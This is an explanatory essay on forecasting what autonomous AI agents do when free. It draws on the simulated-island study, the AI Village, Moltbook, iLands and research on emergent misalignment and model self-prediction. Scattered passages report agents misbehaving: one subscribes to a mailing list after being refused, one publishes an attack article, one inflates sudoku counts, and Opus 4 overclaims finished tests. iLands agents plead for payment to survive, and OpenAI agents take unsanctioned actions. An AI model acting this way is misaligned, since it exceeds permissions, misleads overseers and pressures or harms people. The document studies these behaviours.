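The researchers had not changed the model between the thirty hours and the tests, so any learning had to be in the files. They confirmed this by editing the files. When they erased every mention of making cubes with the rock from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had recorded a false belief that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. When the researchers erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Cloos and colleagues call it a "superstition" on the website where they publish recordings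 of the runs.

Two agents on the same model can behave very differently after a day because each has learned different things, some of them wrong. A designer who knows only the model won't anticipate these differences. But an agent of this kind keeps what it has learned in plain English, which makes forecasting easier because a designer can read it, or delete a line and see what changes.

### The throw that the designers did not know about

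The agents also learned something the researchers didn't know. A block goes higher if the agent throws it while rising in a jump, because the simulator adds part of the agent's own velocity to the throw. For a throw straight up, the launch speed in metres per second is

*s* + 6 + 0.35*v*,

where *s* is the speed the agent asks for, up to a maximum of 10, and *v* is the agent's own upward speed, which is negative when it is falling. An agent standing still can launch a block at 16 metres per second. If it is rising at 10 metres per second, the block leaves at 19.5. The height a block gains grows with the square of its launch speed, so this block rises almost 50% further from the point of release.

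Agent 1 discovered the effect in its sixth hour. Its best standing throw had reached a height of 19.55. It expected a throw during a jump to reach about 26, but the block reached 32.24, and the agent wrote that it didn't fully understand the difference. It then guessed that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed.

The block might have gone higher only because the agent released it from higher up. To test its own explanation, that the block inherited the agent's velocity, the agent threw on the way down, while still above the ground. It predicted a lower peak. The block reached only 16.27, lower than the standing throw, which a higher release point could not explain. The agent stored the rule and used it in later sessions, though it never measured how much velocity the block inherited. It also called the earliest release it had tried optimal without testing an earlier one.

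Press reports, including Infobae's *MIT descubre que los agentes de IA sin tareas asignadas* (2026), credit six agents with the discovery, while elsewhere in their paper Cloos and colleagues count seven. Seven agents' memory files record throwing during a jump as a technique. To be counted among the six, an agent also had to explain that the block takes on the body's velocity and run a test that distinguished this from the effect of a higher release. The seventh agent presumably used the trick without establishing why it worked. The six took between five and 23 hours to make the discovery.

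The researchers didn't know about the effect because they had not written that part of the simulator. They had described the world to Codex, running on GPT-5.5, and it added the 0.35*v* term to the code without being asked. A designer who read the code before any agent reached the island could have predicted the technique. Trial runs would also have revealed it. If each run has a 6 in 13 chance of producing the technique, at least one of five runs will produce it about 95% of the time.

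The technique was therefore new to the designers, but it is easy to understand, since javelin throwers run before throwing for a similar reason. Like AlphaGo's move 37, the throw was an unexpected way to reach a goal. The agents, unlike AlphaGo, also chose the goal themselves, but any child would understand wanting to throw something higher.

### Whether the agents were playing

Cloos and colleagues look for four signs of play: inventing unnecessary rules, returning to an activity and varying it, treating objects as if they were something else, and pursuing goals for their own sake without being too attached to them. They draw on writers such as the historian Johan Huizinga and the philosopher Bernard Suits, and on Gordon Burghardt's work on animals. Agent 1's circle of cubes is an example of an unnecessary rule. In an example of make-believe, agent 10 built a clock face out of twelve blocks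 and, at four in the afternoon, stood where the hour hand should be.

Agent 10 also gave the best example of doing something for its own sake. In its 22nd hour, it wrote a program to juggle two blocks, which reported ten successful rounds out of ten. It built a "Juggler's Monument" to celebrate, then tried for fifty rounds, and the program counted all fifty in 2.4 seconds. But a block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent realised that, after the first round, it had been catching the blocks again before they had properly left. It cancelled the record, added a delay and managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

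Sims's creatures fell over because falling scored well, which exploited a loophole in someone else's measure of success. Agent 10 found a loophole in its own measure and closed it, although nobody would have penalised it for leaving the record alone. This suggests that it was trying to juggle rather than to reach a number, but the same behaviour could come from a habit of careful work. A programming assistant has probably learned in training to check whether its programs did what they reported, and the researchers had instructed it to correct false beliefs immediately.

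Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told *MIT Technology Review* that the behaviour was impressive but that she wanted more evidence about the cognitive processes behind it. According to UNN, she thinks the models may really be playing, but that the paper does not establish this. Cloos and colleagues partly agree. They call their account behavioural, leave open whether the agents enjoy anything, and do not identify the mechanism behind the behaviour.

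Nathan Cloos goes further in an interview for *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a report by the Czech public television channel ČT24. He argues that the agents' activity resembles human and animal play more than superficially because it made them better at new tasks, as play does for children. The edited memory files show that the agents' notes caused much of the improvement. But an agent that spent thirty hours studying the island for an exam would also take useful notes. To connect the improvement with play, the researchers would need a third group that spent the same time on assigned practice.

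Yiu's doubt is about motives and mental processes, so it doesn't count against the resemblance in behaviour. Someone watching agent 9 bowl would recognise what it was doing, whether or not it was playing in the full sense.

### What a forecaster could have anticipated

Designers could not realistically have forecast the agents' exact acts, since 13 copies with the same starting point produced 13 different histories. They could have forecast the kinds of activity much more easily. Someone who knew what was on the island could have guessed that agents would stack the cubes, climb the platforms and make patterns. They would have been right about most of the Opus agents, but they would have overestimated the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents and wrongly expected agent 12 to climb.

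Much of the detail came from human culture, as we would expect from a model that learned from human writing. Examples include bowling, basketball, constellations and writing names on things. Cloos and colleagues argue that the behaviour cannot all be a replay of memorised examples, because the agents learned facts about an island that did not exist when the developers trained the model. They are right about techniques such as the mid-air throw, but the themes could still have come from training.

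The agents explained themselves in English as they went along, so a reader can nearly always tell what an agent was trying to do at a given moment. Their goals over the whole thirty hours, if they had any, are much less clear. Agent 12 may have drawn because it wanted to draw, because it wanted to avoid repeating itself, or because it thought it couldn't climb and had nothing better to do.

Nothing that Cloos and colleagues describe seems beyond human conception, but their method was poorly suited to finding such an activity. To compare the runs, they watched recordings, drew up a list of twenty activities, such as "bowling" and "constellation", and had a language model assign each stretch of an agent's time to one of them. The model could put activities that fitted none of the names in a category such as "other sport" or "other experiment". It merged anything shorter than five minutes into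 the activity before or after. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list limits how much variety they can detect. An activity that humans had no concept of would have ended up under the nearest familiar name.

Claude Opus 4.7 both ran the agents and did the labelling, so it may share their way of describing things. It also read the agents' own commentary along with the record of what they did. If an agent called a scatter of blocks a galaxy, the labeller was likely to label it one too. A similar problem affects the search for play. The researchers had a language model read every run on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi with the full prompt and list each episode that showed at least one of the four signs. It listed 682 episodes, an average of about 38 per run for Opus, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. These figures show how often a model finds play when it is told to look for it. They would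 be more informative alongside a count from agents working on an assigned job.

Cloos and colleagues have released the transcripts and memory files, so other researchers can look for activity that the names hide. They could start with the stretches the model labeled "other", remove the agent's commentary, and ask several people who haven't seen the list to describe what the agent is doing. If the descriptions differed widely, or if people could describe the movements but not suggest a purpose, those stretches would be worth studying more closely.

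## What agents running in the open have chosen to do

The agents on the simulated island had nobody to talk to, and every hour the researchers cleared away whatever they had built. Agents running in the open can use real websites and email, deal with people and other agents, and keep a project going for months. They can therefore take up activities that no experimenter thought of allowing, such as writing to a stranger. But observers have much less control. They often don't know what an agent's owner has told it, they can't rerun the same week with one thing changed, and people may steer the agent while it runs.

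### Free weeks in the AI Village

AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, has run a group of agents called the AI Village since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, full internet access, an email account and a group chat with the others, according to AI Village's review of its first nine months. Staff give the group a new goal every one to four weeks. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. It now has 27 running for eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

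AI Digest's timeline lists several periods in 2025 when the staff let the agents choose what to do. In May, the agents wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction story together. During a free week in August, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, but the group mostly documented supposed computer faults that were probably the agents' own mistakes.

AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026) describe in more detail what individual agents chose later. These are the choices of seven agents that took part in at least two of the three weeks.

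| Agent | October 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Archived AI research papers | Emptied its inbox | Wrote a checker for calendar files |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Made computer art | Wrote to people about philosophy | Helped build a website for the Village's history |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compiled a news digest | Catalogued supposed computer faults | Tried to repair its email program |
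| GPT-5.1 | – | Emptied its inbox | Wrote safety rules for civic projects |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Wrote to people about philosophy | Published an appeal with a human researcher |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | Catalogued supposed computer faults | Built a dashboard |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | Built a dashboard | Built a dashboard |

DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 stayed fairly close to their earlier choices, while Sonnet 4.5 did something different each time. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that DeepSeek won the agents' election to decide who would set the group's goal, and the group built a text adventure game rather than another dashboard. A forecast of "tools, archives and essays" would have been right about most of the table, but those categories are broad enough to cover most work done on an office computer.

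The agents were also less free than the titles suggest. In October, a staff member called Adam asked them not to make documents or spreadsheets, not to report supposed bugs, and preferably not to all pick the same goal. In December he asked for something "entirely new" and suggested emptying their inboxes on the side, which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 then did. In February his colleague Shoshannah urged the agents not to "sleep, wait, or monitor". The staff therefore requested some of the variety in the table. Their requests are also evidence of what the agents did without them, since the staff would have had little reason to discourage waiting if no agent had been waiting.

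The rule about bugs comes closest to an experiment. Adam didn't repeat it in December, and both Gemini agents began the week by naming imaginary faults, such as "The Toast Blockade", and collecting them in an "Atlas of Friction". Adam then explained that the faults were nearly always their own wrong clicks. Gemini 3 Pro accepted this but kept writing reference works about the faults, this time a guide with laws such as "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

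This looks like a habit of Google's models, but the Village can't establish that because it runs only one copy of each model, with one memory. AI Village's review asks whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would behave the same way, or whether this copy had convinced itself by recording so many faults. Gemini 3 Pro had its own memory, which is some evidence for a shared tendency. But the two agents also shared a chat, where false beliefs spread easily. OpenAI's o3 once convinced every agent that it had a nonexistent list of 93 contacts, and the group lost more than eight hours as a result.

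### What the agents' profiles are worth

AI Digest also publishes a profile of each agent. The profile *Claude Opus 4.6* describes an agent that produces far more than anyone can use, including an archive with 44,363 "chambers". When free to pick its own goals, the agent wrote tarots, bestiaries and dozens of meditations. The profile *Claude Opus 4.7* describes one that finds a number it can increase and then increases it. That agent logged 32,700 completed sudokus in one day and wrote 255 essays in another. When Adam objected to the sudokus, it agreed that they were "almost pure volume gaming".

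A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote both profiles, and at least one detail looks wrong. The first profile credits Opus 4.6 with building a 46-section handbook, but the account of the February week describes a joint effort in which Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed the 46th section. Another Claude model summarised that week, so that account may also contain mistakes. The project's review covers 2025, before either agent joined, but it reports something similar in earlier Claude agents. Opus 4, for example, claimed to have completed more than 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. According to the review, AI companies clearly did not intend such quirks.

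Each profile includes a worksheet on which the agent says what it would do with a free day. Opus 4.6 answered that it would write a generator of fictional islands, read about something obscure and build a small toy. That answer fits the bestiaries fairly well, but not the toolkit for park cleanups that it made in February. Opus 4.7 expected to read a long novel and write a useless program that invents constellations. Its mass-produced sudokus are very different, but much of its recorded work served assigned goals, and one of Cloos and colleagues' agents on the same model did lay out constellations in its free time. AI Digest says the agents filled in the worksheets on their first day, but the recordings it links to are from September, months after both agents joined, so the answers may not have been written in advance.

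The two agents' stated tastes were much more alike than their projects. Both said they would live in Lisbon, and both named *Outer Wilds* as their favourite video game. Opus 4.7 also said that every version of itself picks the same degree, cognitive science, but Opus 4.6 had picked philosophy.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that acts for its user without waiting for commands, according to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026). Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated whether they were conscious, declared humanity obsolete and begun to invent a language that people couldn't understand. Many people took this as a sign that the agents had developed their own aims.

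Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collects reasons to doubt that the activity on Moltbook was the agents' own. About 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. A security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

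Even when an agent wrote its own posts, its owner had usually defined its character. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in text files, and concludes that the owner determines which topics the agent discusses. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because such files can have less effect than their writers expect, as the curiosity file apparently did on the simulated island. But an observer who hasn't read an agent's files can't tell whether the agent or its owner came up with its religion.

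Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell which accounts were autonomous and which were influenced by their owners. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and an owner who tells it to post interrupts this pattern. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posts were, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

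*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting reveals a machine but argues that irregular posting doesn't reveal a person, because an agent can wake up and decide not to post. In a simple model where an agent posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its long-run score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71, so Li's method would not count it as autonomous even if its owner never intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. Skipping posts at random can't push the score above 1, but a long break can. For example, nineteen gaps of four hours and one of 48, perhaps because the owner's laptop was shut, give a score of about 1.5.

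Li's 15.3% therefore probably underestimates the share of agents that ran by themselves, but it may overestimate the share that chose their own subjects, because an owner can tell an agent to promote a cryptocurrency and then leave it to do so every four hours.

Li also looked for the origins of six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would include no clearly autonomous agent about 37% of the time (0.847^6). Stewart's tracing of individual screenshots is better evidence that people were involved, because it doesn't depend on timing.

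### Why a strange post is weak evidence

Suppose one owner in a hundred tells an agent to post something outrageous, and one agent in a thousand would do so unprompted. Among 1,000 agents, about ten will post something outrageous because their owners told them to, and one will do so by itself. A reader who sees one of these posts should think it about ten times more likely that an owner asked for it than that the agent chose to write it, even though 99% of owners made no such request. These figures are invented, but people who want attention have an obvious reason to order strange posts, and readers share strange posts more than dull ones.

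A few accounts can also make a theme look more popular than it is. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the busiest account on Moltbook made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. The study did not check that the accounts were run by machines, or compare them with people discussing the same subjects on an ordinary forum.

Some of the agents probably wrote about consciousness without being asked. *Autoreflection* examines three early ones whose posting patterns no human could plausibly have kept up, and whose comments described their own software accurately. But the philosopher Susan Schneider, in Nautilus' *ChatGPT Gave Out My Office Address. Then Someone Showed Up*, says that agents learn from human writing, "so of course they talk about consciousness and religion and revolution". Writing about a religion also doesn't show that an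 agent has it as a goal. An agent with that goal should return to it even when nobody is replying, and give up something else to pursue it.

### An agent on a researchers' mailing list

On 15 October 2026, an account called Velvet Vale introduced itself to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, which has more than 7,500 subscribers. According to Infobae's *Un agente de IA entró sin permiso a un foro de expertos* (2026), it said it was an AI agent that had been reading the list for weeks, and asked whether an openly identified AI could take part. Dozens of members replied that they did not consent to the use of their messages. The administrators removed the account about an hour later, explaining that they had refused the same agent months earlier and that it had subscribed anyway.

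Some members suspected a scam, a covert experiment or a publicity stunt. Another suggested that an ordinary person had made the agent and told it to follow academic discussions of AI. Infobae reports that *Wired* later confirmed this. Heute's *KI sorgt für Aufruhr bei 7.500 Forschern* identifies the person as Kevin Quinn of Oklahoma, who said he had created the agent to keep him company and had noticed hardly any of its emails. Huxiu's *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026) adds that he did not feel guilty.

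Quinn had therefore supplied the subject and roughly the kind of activity. He did not foresee that the agent would join this list and introduce itself, but someone who had read his instruction could easily have guessed that it would subscribe to something similar. The most surprising step is that it subscribed after the administrators had refused. It may have looked for a way around them, or it may have kept no record of their answer, as Nachkov and colleagues' agent forgot which exercises it had finished. The agent's memory files from those months might show which explanation is right.

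An agent can do something harmful that its instructions never mention. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent that published an article attacking the blog's author. Its operator later came forward, and its configuration was tame, with no instruction to be malicious. The author leaves open whether the operator had steered the agent or the agent had rewritten its own goals. Agents can also act in unforeseen ways to serve a goal they were given. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test took unsanctioned actions that their developer had not foreseen, in pursuit of an assigned evaluation.

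### Agents that write to strangers

Other agents have been emailing researchers individually. Many of them come from iLands, a platform where users create AI characters with their own memories, objectives and assets. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, received more than 50 messages from them in a week. One agent offered to make a portrait of the AI researcher Toby Walsh for $20 and told him the payment was vital to its survival.

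The requests for money are fairly easy to explain. According to Inc. Russia, an iLands agent goes dormant when it runs out of tokens, the units that pay for its use of AI models, and it can earn more by selling services. Based on Bostrom's argument about useful means, we would expect an agent with almost any goal to ask for money under those rules. We would also expect it based on human stories in which someone begs for their life.

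The platform's co-founder, Lijin Chen, said that the company had not expected agents to look for research partners. This admission is useful because it comes from a named designer and concerns a kind of activity rather than a specific act. But any scientist would recognise research collaboration.

An agent running on Claude Opus 5 emailed Cameron Berg, who studies whether AI systems report being conscious, under the name Isabella Cognita. It offered its own perspective to help his research, according to Tom's Guide's *'I’m not trying to convince you of anything'*. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* repeats Berg's remark to the *New York Times* that such systems seem to have "some sort of autonomous interest" in their own experience.

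He may be right, since Claude models have often turned to the subject of their own nature in controlled experiments too. But the emails Berg receives are poor evidence of that interest, because an agent that wants a reply from him has good reason to write about consciousness, whatever it cares about. Huxiu reports that one agent, ColonistOne, said it had contacted 2,142 addresses, 1,036 of them academic. A researcher who read everything such an agent had sent, along with its owner's instructions, could see whether it kept bringing up consciousness with people who had never mentioned it.

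## Direct measures of predictability and novelty

After iLands' agents had started looking for research partners, the company's co-founder said it had not expected them to, but hindsight could have influenced that answer. Researchers have avoided this problem by asking people to predict an AI's behaviour before they see the result. They have done this for several kinds of behaviour, although mostly for responses to set questions.

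### A result that few researchers expected

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without revealing which one they had found. Owain Evans, who worked on the study, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in this small survey did not expect the result, and that he did not know of any theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, calls the result highly unexpected and takes this as a sign of an alarming gap in people's understanding of these systems.

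A rating of surprise is less informative than a probability, because one researcher might call a result very surprising if she gave it a 1% chance and another if he gave it 15%. Respondents failed to predict what kind of behaviour the training would produce, but the survey also shows that the result was easy to conceive, because they could understand a description of it and say how likely it seemed.

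The effect was also far from universal. Betley and colleagues' version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a small set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objects that the highest rates come from questions the researchers picked by hand or made to resemble the training data. The rate on an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, was only 4 to 5%, and the follow-up reported 6%. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the usual method overestimates the effect because it counts some answers that don't belong. At a rate of 5%, a developer would need to ask 14 questions to have an even chance of seeing a misaligned answer, so she could miss the change even after training.

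In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer model, and that it also appeared in reasoning models and in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. He suggested that the narrow training encourages malice in one area while nothing encourages the model to stay good elsewhere. This explains why the malice can spread. The persona account, on which the model takes on the character of someone who would write such code, gives a reason why it does. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

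### Forecasting what training will do to a model

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters can predict such effects from the training data. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 failings, such as deception and flattery. Each of their more than 5,000 forecasting questions asks whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a particular failing. They held out the five most capable models and some datasets for the test, so forecasters had to predict the behavior of stronger models from experience with weaker ones.

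Chen and colleagues scored forecasters partly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the failing appeared as riskier than one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. When they gave 17 leading AI models 100 training examples and asked for a probability, the best model scored 0.653. Their own system scored 0.801. It uses an AI auditor to search the dataset and rate how coherently the data push a model towards the failing and how broadly they push it towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failing appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. Of the two ratings, the formula relies almost entirely on breadth.

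They also used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the failing appeared, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The failings appeared in about 22% of test cases, so someone who always said 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The system scored 0.134, about a fifth lower, which is a useful improvement but leaves a lot unpredicted.

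Every question in this test also named the failing. A forecaster that works through a list of 16 failings can't predict one that isn't on the list. Chen and colleagues suggest hiding some failings while they build the forecaster, then checking whether it still predicts that a dataset will cause some kind of harm.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied side effects more generally by strengthening one of 24 traits at a time in three open models and measuring how the others changed. A typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. They then compared several ways to predict the side effects of training a model on 50 example answers. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured side effects, where 1 means the forecast put them all in the right order and 0 means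 it ordered them no better than chance.

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model, in its system prompt, to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment | about 0.35 at best |
| How the nearest human traits go together | 0.32 |

For the last forecast, Claude supplied the correlations between human traits, and the researchers assumed that the models' traits would move together in the same way. Thinking of the models as people would have worked about as well as relying on Claude's judgement, but it would have led to some bad mistakes. For example, training the models to be more cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests, which is the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology.

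The best forecast came from doing the same thing to another model and observing the result. This method is useful to a developer who has a similar model to experiment on, but less useful when the new model is unlike any before it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) also found that a system trained specifically to forecast another model's behaviour did better than two frontier models that simply read the material. The trained system adapted to new datasets after brief further training.

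More capable models are not always harder to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single inferred belief could account for a model's decisions about a case. In highly capable models, it accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in their actions across three domains. It accounted for much less in weaker models, as we would expect if stronger models act more consistently on their beliefs. However, the researchers set the decisions, so the observer knew what was at stake, as with Deep Blue. Someone observing an idle agent may not know this.

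### Whether models can predict themselves

If a model could predict its own behaviour, a designer could ask an agent what it would do with a free day. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. They then asked both models to predict properties of Llama's responses to new prompts, such as the second character, without writing out the response first.

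Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more data about Llama hardly improved its predictions. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour more often than its old (35.4% against 21.7%).

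The advantage depended on the task. The models could not beat a simple guess when predicting the length of their reply, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be favourable. They also had no special insight into whether they would back down when a user challenged them. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. A free day is much longer than a film review, so the successes at predicting single characters of text are weak evidence that an agent could forecast its own free day.

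A model might also predict itself well without looking inward. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. An identical twin might likewise predict her sister's choices by asking what she herself would do. Later experiments give conflicting evidence on whether models have any advantage in predicting themselves beyond this similarity. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict it more than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models trained on the same information about each other predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves.

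Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest test of what models say about themselves. They measured the behaviour of 12 models (counting some twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in each way in different situations. The average correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

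When Blandfort and Pawar asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, the models did at least as well, at 0.28. Averaging what the other models said about themselves gave 0.35. The models therefore seem to have answered from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They also made themselves look better than a generic agent, putting their own rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower. An agent that says it would spend a free day reading a long novel may similarly be describing what an agreeable AI assistant would do.

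Blandfort and Pawar also found that trial runs can be poor predictors of behaviour. They had a program invent new situations from the same descriptions, then used each model's behaviour in them to predict its behaviour in the real tests. The correlation averaged only 0.14, although it was 0.56 for one test of serious misbehaviour by agents. Designers who want to predict what an agent will do when left alone should therefore test it in conditions very close to the real ones. For example, the behaviour of Szeider's agents, which had only a memory and a message line, might be a poor guide to how the same models would behave with a web browser.

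### Surprising for ever, but not beyond learning

A forecaster who learns an agent's habits may still fall behind if the agent keeps moving on to new things. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing new things that an observer can keep learning from. The system produces a sequence of things, each of which could be a day's activity. The observer has seen the first *t* products and tries to predict product number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error, which we can measure by Shannon surprise, and let E stand for the average over chance. The definition has two conditions.

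- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. If the observer stops watching, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict.
- Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. The more the observer has watched, the easier it is to predict any given product.

If a machine prints random digits, nobody can guess which one will come next. An observer who knows that all ten digits are equally likely faces log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of surprise at every digit. The machine still isn't novel, because the thousandth digit is no harder to predict than the tenth. Watching longer would help her only if she didn't know the odds, and only until she had worked them out.

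Turing's machine that types "0 = 1" over and over fails for a different reason. Suppose an observer doesn't know that the machine will never change, and uses a standard rule to estimate the chance of another identical line after *n* of them as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight lines her estimate is 9/10, which leaves 0.15 bits of surprise, and after 98 lines it is 99/100, which leaves about 0.014 bits. Her surprise shrinks as she watches, so the machine is learnable. But at any point she finds distant lines no harder to predict than the next one, so it isn't novel.

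Suppose an agent invents a new game every day, starting with stacking blocks and later adding scores, then opponents, then rules for changing the rules. To someone who stopped watching after five days, day 6 might carry 4 bits of surprise and day 50 might carry 12. If she had watched the first 49 days, day 50 might carry only 5 bits, because she would have seen most of its ingredients. These figures are invented. The agent would be open-ended to her if later games always became harder to predict from what she had already seen, and watching more games always made them easier to predict. A real agent would probably run out of new games eventually. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants, but whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

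The result also depends on what the observer is trying to predict. An observer predicting the shape of each of Agent 9's hourly patterns on the simulated island might have continued to be surprised, but one predicting only the kind of activity would soon have found the agent as predictable as the machine that types "0 = 1".

Learnability is a test of the claim that an AI's goal is beyond human conception. If people could not understand the goal even after seeing examples and hearing explanations, more of either would not help them predict what the agent would do when the goal affected its choice. Then E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] would stay as high as E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)], and the second condition would fail.

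The observer would have to predict the behavior that depends on the machine's purpose. Anyone could learn when the machine with the unfathomable purpose waters its garden, but nobody could learn to predict what it would do if the garden flooded or someone offered it a different one. Failing the second condition is therefore necessary for a goal to be beyond conception, but it isn't sufficient, since random digits also can't be learned beyond their odds and there is nothing in them to understand.

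The choice of observer matters too. Hughes and colleagues point out that at some stage an average player can no longer learn from AlphaZero's play. Grandmasters who studied its chess did improve. Specialists might similarly work out a goal that one group of volunteers could not.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because otherwise it could not keep making discoveries. In 2024, they argued that language models were not yet open-ended and that training on ever larger collections of existing text was unlikely to make them so.

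### How alike open-ended answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found so much repetition in language models' writing that they compared the models to a single mind. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They had more than 70 models each answer 100 of these requests 50 times, with the temperature at 1 to encourage variety. To compare two answers, they used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

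Across the 25 models that the researchers report in detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. If one answer compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief, the ideas differ, but both answers are short metaphors about time in similar prose. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32% score above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so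 some convergence remains.

Counts of ideas are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. A designer who predicted a river would usually have been right, whichever model she was asked about. But answers varied less for time than for most of the 12 topics they tried, so she would have done worse with most of the others.

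Many people would also say "a river", a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither team knows whether people's answers would vary more than the models' do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers their human participants submitted.

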